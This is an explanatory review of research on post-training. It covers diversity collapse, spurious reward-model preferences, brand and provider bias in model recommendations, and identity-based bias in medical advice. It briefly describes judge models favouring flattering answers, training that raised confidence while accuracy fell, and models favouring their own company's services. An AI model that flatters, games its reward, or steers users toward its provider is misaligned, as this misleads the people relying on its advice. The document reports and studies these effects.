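Fine-tuning and preference training both narrow a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems from a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, a form of preference training. Fine-tuning caused the larger drop, and DPO then removed about half of the remaining variation.

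Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made a similar comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using three versions of Olmo 3 and averaging the results over 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which here rewards answers mainly on tasks where software can check them.

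| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, which used answers from only two other models. Instruct started from that fine-tuned model, regained some variety by training on a broader mix of answers, and then lost much of it during DPO. The effect of each stage therefore seems to depend on the training data as well as the method. Turning off the Think models' chain of thought did not restore the lost variety.

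Less variety can also mean fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on one set of programming problems. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, in *Scalable Power Sampling*, cite growing evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mainly by sharpening the base model's distribution. Sharpening helps when the most likely answer tends to be correct, as in many maths problems. But a request for running shoes may have ten good answers, and sharpening then removes nine of them.

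Other findings make it harder to state a general rule. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers varied more than the target data, and that fine-tuning could correct either too much or too little variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. A small dataset used after pretraining can therefore create a fixed choice directly, without sharpening a lean from pretraining.

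### Spurious features in reward models

Raters can also favour features unrelated to what an answer recommends. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may judge by superficial features instead of evaluating an answer carefully. A reward model trained on their choices can then learn to score long answers or bulleted lists more highly.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests which features affect reward models' choices, using counterfactual pairs in which one answer has more of a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It compares the choices of four reward models with human judgments on 100 pairs per feature. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human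 majority in 39.4% of cases.

The reward models and people agreed most about lists, disagreeing only about 15% of the time, so a strong preference for lists may partly reflect what readers want. They disagreed more than half the time about jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. All three are now old, so current judges may differ.

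The reward models' training data may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can learn such a lean as a rule and apply it where it doesn't belong. In the counterfactual pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's.

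How strongly raters favour a feature does not alone determine how much a language model will pick it up. Ferrara and colleagues also trained models on choices by 227 real raters, who favoured longer answers and formatted answers about equally, at roughly 73% each. DPO lengthened two models' answers by an average of 96 and 68 tokens, but increased their use of formatting by no more than chance could explain. The raters may have had good reasons for some of these choices, since a longer answer can contain more useful detail.

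When developers block an easier way to earn reward, training can make a model sound more confident instead. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for each extra token. The answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The reward model evidently still gave higher scores to confident answers, so training increased confidence once longer answers no longer raised the reward.

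Length, lists and jargon mainly change how a recommendation reads. Flattery and confidence could also change which option the model recommends. For example, endorsing a buyer's favourite brand or naming one clear winner might score better than explaining that three products are equally suitable. None of these experiments tested this with real recommendations.

### Three training methods compared

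Fine-tuning and preference training can respond differently to the same spurious correlation. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning on good answers with two preference methods, DPO and KTO. DPO learns from pairs of answers, while KTO learns from individual answers labelled good or bad. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern, then tested them on a wider range of questions.

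In one task, for example, the good answers to questions about a document always contained a date, whether or not the question called for one. In another, called omission, the good answer was always "no answer". In a maths task, every correct result lay between 1 and 5. The table gives the three models' average accuracy, in percent, with 10% and 90% of the data affected.

| Task and spurious pattern | Fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
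|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths, results from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents, certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents, dates | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents, answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents, omission | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
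| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

The preference methods were far more accurate in maths, and fine-tuning was usually more accurate on documents. But fine-tuning was less robust, with the largest drops in accuracy, especially on omission, where the model probably learned to imitate the words "no answer". DPO never lost more than three points in these seven tasks. Two further instruction tasks are poor tests of robustness because every method averaged below 14% on them.

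The DPO models may have resisted the spurious pattern partly because training changed them less. Shuieh and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, almost seven times higher for fine-tuning than for DPO. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between methods, so a fairer test would compare models that had learned the intended task equally well.

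The stable scores are compatible with the experiment on signatures, in which DPO turned a moderate lean into a nearly fixed choice, because the two experiments measured different things. Ferrara and colleagues counted how often the favoured feature appeared. Shuieh and colleagues checked whether answers to document questions were correct, so a model could score well even if it added a needless date to every answer. For recommendations, how often a feature appears matters more, because a model can name the same acceptable brand to everyone without giving a wrong answer.

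### What remains unknown about commercial models

These experiments give several possible explanations for a commercial model that recommends one brand far more often than its share of the training text would suggest. The lean might come from pretraining, from a small fine-tuning set full of one brand, from raters or a reward model that favour familiar names, or from a low sampling temperature. The brand might also be better. Most companies don't publish the training data, the raters' choices, the reward model or the value of β, so outsiders usually can't tell how much each factor contributes.

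The open models may also be a poor guide to the size of the effect. The controlled tests of planted correlations used models with at most 70 billion parameters and one or a few spurious patterns at a time. Commercial training mixes many sources of feedback, and companies may already correct for length, flattery or repetition. Such choices matter, since two versions of Olmo 3 lost their variety at different stages despite going through the same sequence of training methods.

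Outsiders can test the effect of sampling if a company lets users set the temperature or see the model's probabilities. They can then check whether a recommendation the model always gives comes from a 51% lean or a 99% one. To find out whether pretraining or preference training produced that lean, they need copies of the model from each stage. The developers of Olmo and Tulu release these copies, but most companies do not.

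## Recommendations of products, medicines and software

Several companies often sell medicines with the same active ingredient, the chemical that treats the disease. A cheap generic copy should usually work as well as the original brand, so medicines are a good way to test how language models choose between products. In October 2026, Junya Sato, Daiju Ueda and colleagues published a study in *Nature Health* in which five models had to make this choice.

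### Brands of the same drug

Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, reports that researchers wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios for 123 combinations of disease and drug. Each scenario specified the disease and the active ingredient, and the patients differed in their demographic and socioeconomic backgrounds. The researchers tested Google's MedGemma and Gemini 3.1 Flash, Meta's Llama 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five are older than the strongest models of late 2026. The five tested models gave about 880,000 answers, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a press release from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which supported the research.

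The US Food and Drug Administration had approved an average of 5.5 products per ingredient, so an even split would have given each product about 18% of the first choices. Instead, one product for each ingredient received an average of 97.5%. The five models mostly agreed on which product to favour, but this is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be, because the models probably learned from much of the same web text.

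Concentrated recommendations are not necessarily a fault. If one of five equivalent products is the cheapest, an ideal adviser might name it every time, and a low sampling temperature can turn even a slight tendency towards one product into a nearly unanimous choice. The choice of product matters more. The models recommended brand-name drugs over generics, and Ueda said that most of the recommended products were highly visible in Google searches or had their own Wikipedia pages.

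Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, reports that the models tended not to recommend recently approved products or the ones doctors prescribe most often, and sometimes recommended products no longer on the market. 24 Канал's *Будьте осторожны с советами чат-ботов* (2026) reports that the recommendations matched real prescriptions in only 29.7% of answers and that the models chose the most expensive option in 74.5% of cases.

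The researchers also simulated replacing the products patients actually receive with the models' recommendations, and found that pharmacies would pay $55.6 million more a year. Wanjek describes this as roughly eleven times the original total, while Pace gives an increase of just over 1%. The original bill would be about $5 million by Wanjek's figure and about $5 billion by Pace's, so they cannot both be right. The larger increase seems more likely, since JST says that costs could rise markedly. An elevenfold total is an increase of 1,000%, so the 1% may be a misprint.

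Costs can multiply like this when most patients currently take generics. Suppose 95 of 100 patients take a $10 generic and five take a $200 brand, for a total of $1,950. If all 100 took the brand, the total would be $20,000, although every patient would receive the same active ingredient.

When the researchers told the models to put cheaper or generic products first, the models did so somewhat more often but still mostly recommended a small set of products, so the instruction only partly overrode the learned preference. Missing knowledge could be part of the reason, because a model can't pick the cheapest of five products if it hasn't learned their prices.

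The link with search results and Wikipedia is a correlation, and it doesn't prove that either one influenced the models. A common cause could produce the same pattern:

years on the market and promotion → amount of web text → recommendation

years on the market and promotion → search rank and Wikipedia page

In that case, a better search rank would predict a recommendation without causing it. The request may also have favoured brands. Companies often sell generics under the name of the ingredient, so when someone asks for a product, the brand may be the only one with a distinctive name. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a model the approved products with their prices, then swap the brand names between them. If the model then recommended a different product because it now had the same brand name, the name would be the cause.

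### Medicine names read literally

A name can also mislead a model about what a medicine contains. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, tested eight models on 220 traditional Chinese medicines from China's official pharmacopoeia. New Snow Tablets contain no snow, and Bear Bile Capsules contain an extract of bile, not the gallbladder that a literal reading might suggest. Given only a medicine's name and asked for its ingredients, every model got most of the medicines wrong, and a common error was taking the ingredients from the name.

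This shortcut can work because a medicine's name is often a useful clue to its ingredients. Compound Danshen Tablets, for example, contain the herb danshen. But GPT-3.5 tended to list only the herb in the name, while most of the other models added common herbs.

Licorice is an ingredient of 55 of the 220 medicines (25%), but one model specialised in Chinese medicine listed it for 153 (70%), so at least 98 of those answers must have been wrong. The model overused every herb that appears in more than 10% of the medicines, and the more common the herb, the greater the excess. It never mentioned many of the rare herbs.

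These results are easier to judge than a preference for a famous brand, because the pharmacopoeia gives the true frequency of each herb. If a model knows nothing about a medicine, licorice is the best guess, but that guess will be wrong three times out of four. A model that makes it for every unfamiliar medicine will greatly exaggerate how common licorice is.

Li and colleagues then showed models a medicine with a list of ingredients and asked whether the two matched. In half of the cases, the researchers had replaced half of the ingredients with wrong ones. The models were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A general model with 8 billion parameters reached 82% accuracy when given the ten most relevant entries from the pharmacopoeia. Much of the problem was therefore missing knowledge, which the model could usually use when it was provided.

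The study tested GPT-3.5 and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so current models may know many more of these medicines. Its questions were about ingredients rather than recommendations, although a mistake about ingredients could lead to bad advice for someone with an allergy. A more direct test of literal reading would be to invent medicines, add a word such as "snow" to some of their names and check whether models then list snow as an ingredient.

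### Libraries and programming languages

Programmers who ask a model for code often let it choose the libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) examined these choices in eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an outside library without saying which. Other versions of this instruction produced similar preferences.

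The reference solutions for 305 of the tasks did not use NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, but the models used it in answers to 192 of those tasks (63%). Of the tasks for which models imported NumPy, up to 45% had a reference solution without it. These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers collected several answers for each task, and one answer with NumPy may have been enough for the task to count. A reference solution is also only one way to do a task, so using NumPy instead may be sensible.

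The concern here is that the models choose well-known libraries so regularly that they overlook alternatives. This differs from recommending deprecated functions, since NumPy is still widely used. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. Twist and colleagues also compared some of the models' usual choices with similar libraries that were gaining stars faster on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers star projects they like.

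| Type of work | Usual choice (first released) | Alternatives (first released) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations with data | pandas (2010), 58% of tasks | Polars (2020), 0% |
| Web server | Flask (2010), 88% of answers | FastAPI (2018), 9% |
| Computing on several machines | Dask (2015), 52% of answers | Ray (2016), 16%; Celery (2009), 0.4% |

The models' preference for pandas and Flask fits the idea that older libraries have accumulated more training text. Dask is harder to explain this way, because Celery is six years older and both Celery and Ray have more stars. The models may have learned to associate Dask with data science, or Dask may have suited the request better. Stars are a rough measure of interest, so they don't show which library was the best choice.

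The researchers also asked the models for the initial code of five projects for which programmers usually consider Python a poor choice. One was a trading platform that must respond with very little delay, a job better suited to faster languages such as C++ or Rust. The researchers collected 100 answers from each model for each project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust. GPT-4o-mini wrote the trading platform in Python all 100 times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java in 63% of its answers, C++ in 30% and Python in 7%.

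The models often did not follow their own advice. When asked to list the best languages for each project, they ranked the language they used most first in only 7 of the 40 combinations. They did not rank Python highly and sometimes left it off the list, yet they usually wrote in it. Their library choices were only slightly more consistent with their advice, with a statistically significant link in 9 of 40 combinations.

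This is similar to how models knew about Vietnam's new provinces but still gave the old ones. The models could produce a better answer when asked directly, so missing knowledge does not explain their use of Python. But the two requests may call for different answers, because a person who asks for a project's first code may want a short, readable sketch, and Python is good for that. In a fairer test, the request would be for a program that will be put into use and has to meet a specific time limit.

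The amount of Python in public code does not fully explain the preference either. Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub until 2024. Twist and colleagues therefore think an even sample of GitHub would have led to more varied choices, and suspect that developers favoured Python when selecting training data or in later training.

All eight models are now old, and the evidence on newer systems is mixed. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2026 in which models still tended to overlook less popular libraries that would have worked as well. Twist and colleagues cite another 2026 study, which found early signs that coding agents working in existing projects make more varied choices and are more careful about adding new libraries. An existing project gives the model more information about what fits, so the model has less need to fall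 back on a default.

### A company's own services

Some companies that build language models also sell online services that programs can use, such as data storage or speech recognition. Catal and colleagues tested whether such a company's models favour its own services when they write code. They used 20 scenarios in which several companies offered comparable services. They tested ten models with ties to Google, OpenAI/Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI with no known ties to these companies.

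The unaffiliated models are necessary because a popular service may be every model's default. In one task that needed a messaging service, Amazon's Nova Pro wrote code for Amazon's SQS, while the other models in the example used Google Cloud Pub/Sub. A Google model that chooses Pub/Sub is therefore doing what many of its rivals do. The researchers measured only the excess:

excess = share of the company's services in its own model's code − their share in the unaffiliated models' code.

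For example, if a Google model uses Google's services in 50% of its answers and the unaffiliated models use them in 40%, the excess is 10 percentage points. The researchers calculated the excess for each scenario and averaged the results. In one version of the prompt, they listed the available services and rotated their order so that no company benefited from being first.

When the models wrote code from a single prompt, six of the ten affiliated models had a statistically significant excess, the largest being 18.8 percentage points. The largest excess rose to 39.2 points when models worked as agents that built a set of ten files over several steps. Four of the ten files did jobs unrelated to the first service. In the strongest case, when a model had chosen its own company's service at the start, that company's services made up 90.3% of the choices in these later files.

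The 90.3% does not by itself prove that the first choice influenced the later ones. A model that used Amazon for 90% of all jobs would produce a similar figure even if each choice were independent. Researchers would need to see what the same model did after starting with another company's service. Using one company can also be sensible, because the customer then has only one account to manage.

Comparing a company's models with unaffiliated ones controls for the general popularity of its services, which affects all the models, but it can't show why the company's own models recommend those services more often. The company might train its models on more of its own documentation, or reward code that uses its services. A Chinese company's model might also have been trained on more Chinese text, in which that company's services are better known. The comparison models may also favor certain services,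 and Catal and colleagues do not assume that they are neutral.

### Advertisements in the prompt

An advertisement next to a question can change a recommendation without any change to the training data. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement. The patient and the possible treatments stayed the same. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it.

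Training could have influenced the 35%, but it can't account for the increase of about 13 points, because the same models answered both versions. A counterfactual pair allows this distinction, while the correlation between drug recommendations and search rank does not. The advertisement's influence also disappears when the advertisement is removed, whereas a preference from training remains in every conversation.

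Training may still affect how easily an advertisement sways a model. Jeannot (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* that, among models available in February 2026, the increase was more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models in the study showed no clear effect.

In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug went from 0% of the answers to 100%, possibly because it was already a close second, which a low sampling temperature can hide. The advertisements mostly moved models between acceptable treatments and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of the written explanations the researchers examined, so a doctor reading an answer would often see no sign of the influence.

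In each conversation, the researchers placed one advertisement directly in the prompt and asked one question. A company that sells advertising could keep the ads out of the text the model reads. The researchers recommend separating promotional material from clinical advice and testing models with and without that material.

### Whether popularity is a good reason

A defender of these recommendations could argue that popular products are popular because they are good. Twist and colleagues accept part of this argument. Well-established libraries are often more reliable, and code that uses them is easier to read and to combine with other code. Many users have already found the faults in a popular library and explained how to fix them. Such a library is a good default recommendation when a request contains no other information.

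The argument is weaker for the drug products. They shared an active ingredient, so the brand's reputation is little evidence of how well the drug works. The models also seem to have favored products that were more visible on the web, and a company can increase that visibility through promotion. They did not recommend the products prescribed most by doctors, who are best able to judge. A brand may still be the better choice, for example if it comes in a slow-release form that suits the patient.

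A better test than comparing recommendations with market share is to add a fact to the prompt that should change the advice and see whether the advice changes. A match with market share would not show that the recommendations are free of spurious correlations, for the same reason that sales of electric cars were an imperfect benchmark.

| Choice | Sensible default | Overweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Brand of a drug | Moves to a cheaper equivalent when the patient can't afford the brand | Keeps the brand, or recommends a product no longer on sale |
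| Ingredients of a medicine | Uses the name only when there is nothing better to go on | Follows the name even when the prompt contains the official list |
| Library | Drops NumPy when the user wants as few libraries as possible | Adds NumPy for work that basic Python does just as well |
| Programming language | Uses Python for a sketch and a faster language when speed is essential | Uses Python for both |
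| Online service | Keeps to the company a project already uses | Favours its own company's service in a new project that would suit a rival's better |

The published studies carried out only parts of these tests. The instruction to choose cheaper drugs comes closest to a full test, and the models responded to it only partially, which suggests that they give brands too much weight. The results for Chinese medicines are more encouraging, since the official text corrected many of the errors. The programming tasks and the comparison of online services reveal strong preferences, but the researchers did not measure whether another choice would have produced a better program.

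Popularity also becomes weaker evidence of quality once many people follow a model's advice. Suppose 100 programmers try two libraries and 70 prefer the first. A model learns to recommend that library, and another 900 programmers adopt it without trying the second. The first library now has 970 of the 1,000 users, but only the original 100 programmers compared the two. If the next model is trained on code from all 1,000, its training data will favor the first library much more strongly than those comparisons support.

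## Recommendations that change with names, dialect and writing style

A model's advice can depend on the people involved as well as on the options. The person may be the user, whose dialect or spelling gives clues to their identity, or someone the model has to judge, such as a patient, job applicant or doctor. Researchers usually study this with counterfactual pairs that differ only in the clue to the person's identity.

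### Dialect and stated identity in shopping

*An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with requests for restaurants written in Southern American English, Indian English and a mix of Hindi and English. In the mix, a question such as "I'm hungry. Where's a good place to eat?" could become "Arre yaar, I'm dying of hunger. Kahan milta hai tasty food?" Each prompt listed 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants, and the model had to pick 20. There were 30 questions in each dialect, each asked with 20 random lists.

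The table shows how many more Indian restaurants the models picked than when the question was in Southern American English.

| Model | Indian English | Hindi-English mix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +3.8 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | +3.1 | no significant difference |
| Mistral 7B | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| GPT-OSS 120B | no significant difference | no significant difference |
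| GPT-OSS 20B | no significant difference | fewer |

Venkateswaran and colleagues suggest that the GPT-OSS models reason better and so recognise the same request when it is worded differently. That might explain the larger model's result, but the smaller one did react to dialect, in the opposite direction from Llama. The prompts also gave the models little other information to use, as in McMilin's sentences about the patient.

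The researchers repeated the test with products from Walmart. When the question mixed Hindi and English, Llama 3.1 70B recommended more sports, home, clothing and exercise products and fewer beauty and personal care products. This shift is harder to defend than the restaurant result, because there is no clear connection between mixing two languages and wanting more exercise equipment.

Dialect can also affect how a model judges the speaker. In the best-known finding, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reported that models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone (cited in Young and Matthews, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*). The restaurant study shows that some newer models still react to dialect. Because it tested different dialects and a different kind of decision, it doesn't show whether newer models still judge speakers unfairly.

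Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for buyers whose race and gender were explicitly stated. They covered 15 combinations of race and gender and collected 225 responses. Words such as "hair", "oil" and "lotion" were typical of the recommendations for Black people, "facial", "tea" and "rice" of those for Asian people, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" of those for White people. A simple classifier distinguished the responses for a minority group from those for White people with 98% accuracy, even after the researchers removed explicit references to race and gender.

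The prompt encouraged these differences by asking why each product would suit a person from that group. The results therefore show which stereotypes GPT-4o draws on when asked to tailor its advice to a group, but not that it would give a Black user different advice about, say, a laptop. The evidence on men and women is unclear because the paper's text and tables contradict each other.

### Preferences between names

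Most people don't state their race or sex when they ask for advice, but their name may suggest both. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave five small open models sentences with a blank, such as one about someone filling out taxes, and asked which of two first names fitted better. Each model answered 60,000 times.

The position of the names had the largest effect. The models chose the name that came first at odds of between 2.5 to 1 and 22 to 1. All five were also less likely to choose male names than female ones, with the odds lower by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. They were more likely to choose popular names too, although this effect was tiny in one model.

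The evidence on race is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that all the models lean towards names more common among White people, but their estimates show this in only three of the five, and the other two lean slightly the other way. Four of the five preferred names from the 1980s to names from the 2010s. This was sometimes sensible, as in a sentence about a person celebrating a 45th birthday.

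### Choosing a doctor

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) tested how much a name matters when the model also has better information. They asked models to choose one of five invented family doctors. They randomly varied each doctor's patient rating, number of reviews, fee and other details, and used the name to suggest gender and ethnicity. Because these features varied independently, they could estimate the effect of each separately. The main test had 3,024 sets of five doctors. Including the additional tests, seven models gave 40,068 usable responses.

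A model that chose at random would pick each doctor 20% of the time. These are some of the changes from that baseline, in percentage points:

| Change | Effect on being chosen | Equivalent cut in the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 | $157 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 | $42 |
| Female name instead of male | +2.5 | $12.50 |
| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 | $14 |
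| Hispanic name instead of White | +2.8 | $14 |
| Black name instead of White | +1.3 | $7 |
| East Asian name instead of White | +0.3 | too small to distinguish from zero |

The dollar values in the last column are based on the effect of the fee. Raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered a doctor's chance by 20 points, or 0.2 points per dollar, so the 2.5-point advantage of a female name is equivalent to 2.5/0.2 = $12.50. The effects of gender and ethnicity roughly add together. A Hispanic woman had an advantage of 5.7 points over a White man, equivalent to about $28 a visit.

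Reputation mattered much more than identity. The difference between the two ratings had over 12 times the effect of the doctor's gender. But if many people use the same model, a small, consistent preference can still change which doctors many patients see. The models' explanations would not reveal this preference, since they mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of their stated reasons. This is why researchers have also begun to search automatically for hidden factors in decisions about hiring, loans and admissions.

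Six of the seven models were small open models, and the seventh was GPT-4o-mini. Gillani and Baig also tried four newer Claude models on 50 sets of doctors each. These models chose women 22% to 24% of the time and men 16% to 19%, so the preference for female names may persist. They chose doctors with East Asian names 31% to 36% of the time and doctors with Black names 9% to 13%, which differs from the main results. These figures are only a rough indication because there were so few sets and the models ran inside a coding tool.

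### Labels in emergency care

Medical studies usually change a label describing the patient, such as income. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study by Omar and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* that tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients with the same symptoms.

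The article *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises other results from that study. All nine models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups, with no clinical reason for the difference.

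GPT-5, a newer model, did no better when *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 500 of these emergency cases. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. A rate of 100% means that nothing else about the patient affected the decision. Even a higher average rate of depression in a group would not justify giving the label more weight than all the details of the case. GPT-5 is now old, so current models may behave differently.

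### Pain and opioids

Doctors have often given minority patients less treatment for pain. *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) cites an analysis of US emergency departments in which Black patients were almost 40% less likely than White patients to receive any painkiller. It also reports that GPT-3 had a small gap in the same direction on Q-Pain, a set of cases written by a clinician. The model's probability of denying treatment was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men.

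Roy and colleagues found that four later models almost never denied treatment in Q-Pain's ten postoperative cases, so the yes-or-no question no longer showed a difference in those cases. Some models refuse more often on the wider set of 50 cases. Young and Matthews found that Gemma 3 12B offered an opioid in only 74% of its responses to that set. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports that GPT-4 and Gemini suggested similar opioid treatment across races and sexes.

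In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did find differences when they also varied housing, income and sexual orientation. They gave ten models 1,000 cases of acute pain, each in 34 versions, including one with no label. For patients without cancer, the models recommended opioids in about 38% of unlabelled cases, 41% of cases labelled Black and homeless, and 36% of cases labelled low-income.

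The study gives an odds ratio of 1.73 for Black homeless patients, which sounds much larger than a rise from 38% to 41%. The ratio compares answers to the same case. At that ratio, the chance of an opioid would rise from 50% to 63% in a borderline case, but only from 1% to 1.7% in a clear-cut one. The overall difference is therefore small if most cases are clear-cut.

The models' recommendations also seemed inconsistent with their own risk ratings. On a ten-point scale that combined addiction, drug-seeking and failure to follow treatment, they rated homeless patients 4.3 and unlabelled patients 2.8. Yet they recommended opioids more often for homeless patients and less often for low-income patients, whom they also rated as risky.

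The models gave all groups almost the same pain scores, but this is weak evidence of fairness because each case included the patient's own rating. In a pilot test by Young and Matthews, two of four models copied such a rating every time, and the other two did so in 61% and 83% of responses. A copied score can't reveal a bias, so the researchers removed the patient's rating from their main tests.

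Those tests covered 17 models in 24 configurations, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several open models released in 2026. The researchers stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On Q-Pain, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points out of ten. Under a less strict correction within each configuration, six differences remained significant, all of them higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

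These results are compatible with the opioid study by Omar and colleagues. Young and Matthews could only rule out differences of about 16 percentage points or more in offering an opioid on Q-Pain, so they could easily have missed a three-point gap. They also didn't vary housing or income, and homelessness had some of the largest effects in the earlier study.

Young and Matthews compared these differences with a noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when it gets the same prompt again. Without one, a model that changed 10% of its answers after a change of name might look biased, even if it would have changed 10% of them when the prompt was simply repeated. Changing the patient's identity typically changed answers only 0.5 percentage points more often than repeating the prompt did.

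The choice of model and the form of the question had much larger effects. A White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 matched the expert's dose 86% of the time when it could choose between a low and a high dose, but only 59% when they added a middle dose and "none of the above". Differences between races and sexes were small in every configuration except Llama 3.1 8B without access to medical guidelines. All ten cases came from postoperative care, and the expert always chose the low dose.

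### Tone, typing errors and stigma

The way someone writes can affect a model's recommendations even when it doesn't clearly indicate race or sex. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) studied typing errors and tone in patients' messages, and Roy and colleagues cite their work as evidence that non-clinical details strongly affect models' clinical reasoning. A typing error may mean that the patient was in a hurry or writing in a second language, so a model that uses typing errors to judge the severity of an illness has learned a shortcut.

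The wording of a doctor's notes can also change a model's recommendations. Young and Matthews cite research on emergency care in which a single sentence containing stigmatising language affected models' decisions, and stronger language led to less aggressive treatment. They also cite an audit that used patients' outcomes to judge whether changes in priority were harmful. Mentioning psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use in the notes led models to make harmful changes, but changing the patient's race, language or insurance did not.

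A test that varies only race and sex would miss these problems. Stigmatising wording is also harder to remove than a name, because it may be mixed with useful information. For example, past substance use can affect which painkiller is safe, but it is no reason to doubt that a patient with a broken leg is in pain.

### Why the effects point in different directions

Copying human behaviour from text would explain only some of these results. It should generally lead models to disadvantage the groups that people have disadvantaged. GPT-3's results on pain treatment and the extra scans for high-income patients fit this pattern. So does a finding in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. But copying doesn't predict the preference for female and minority doctors, the higher pain ratings for Black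 patients, or Karvonen and Marks's finding that several models favoured women and Black applicants in hiring.

One possible explanation is overcorrection, since training models to avoid discrimination may push some decisions past neutral. Gillani and Baig favour this explanation for their results but did not test it. Pain studies give it some support, because the earlier gap against Black patients has disappeared or slightly reversed in newer models. However, those models also differ from GPT-3 in many other ways.

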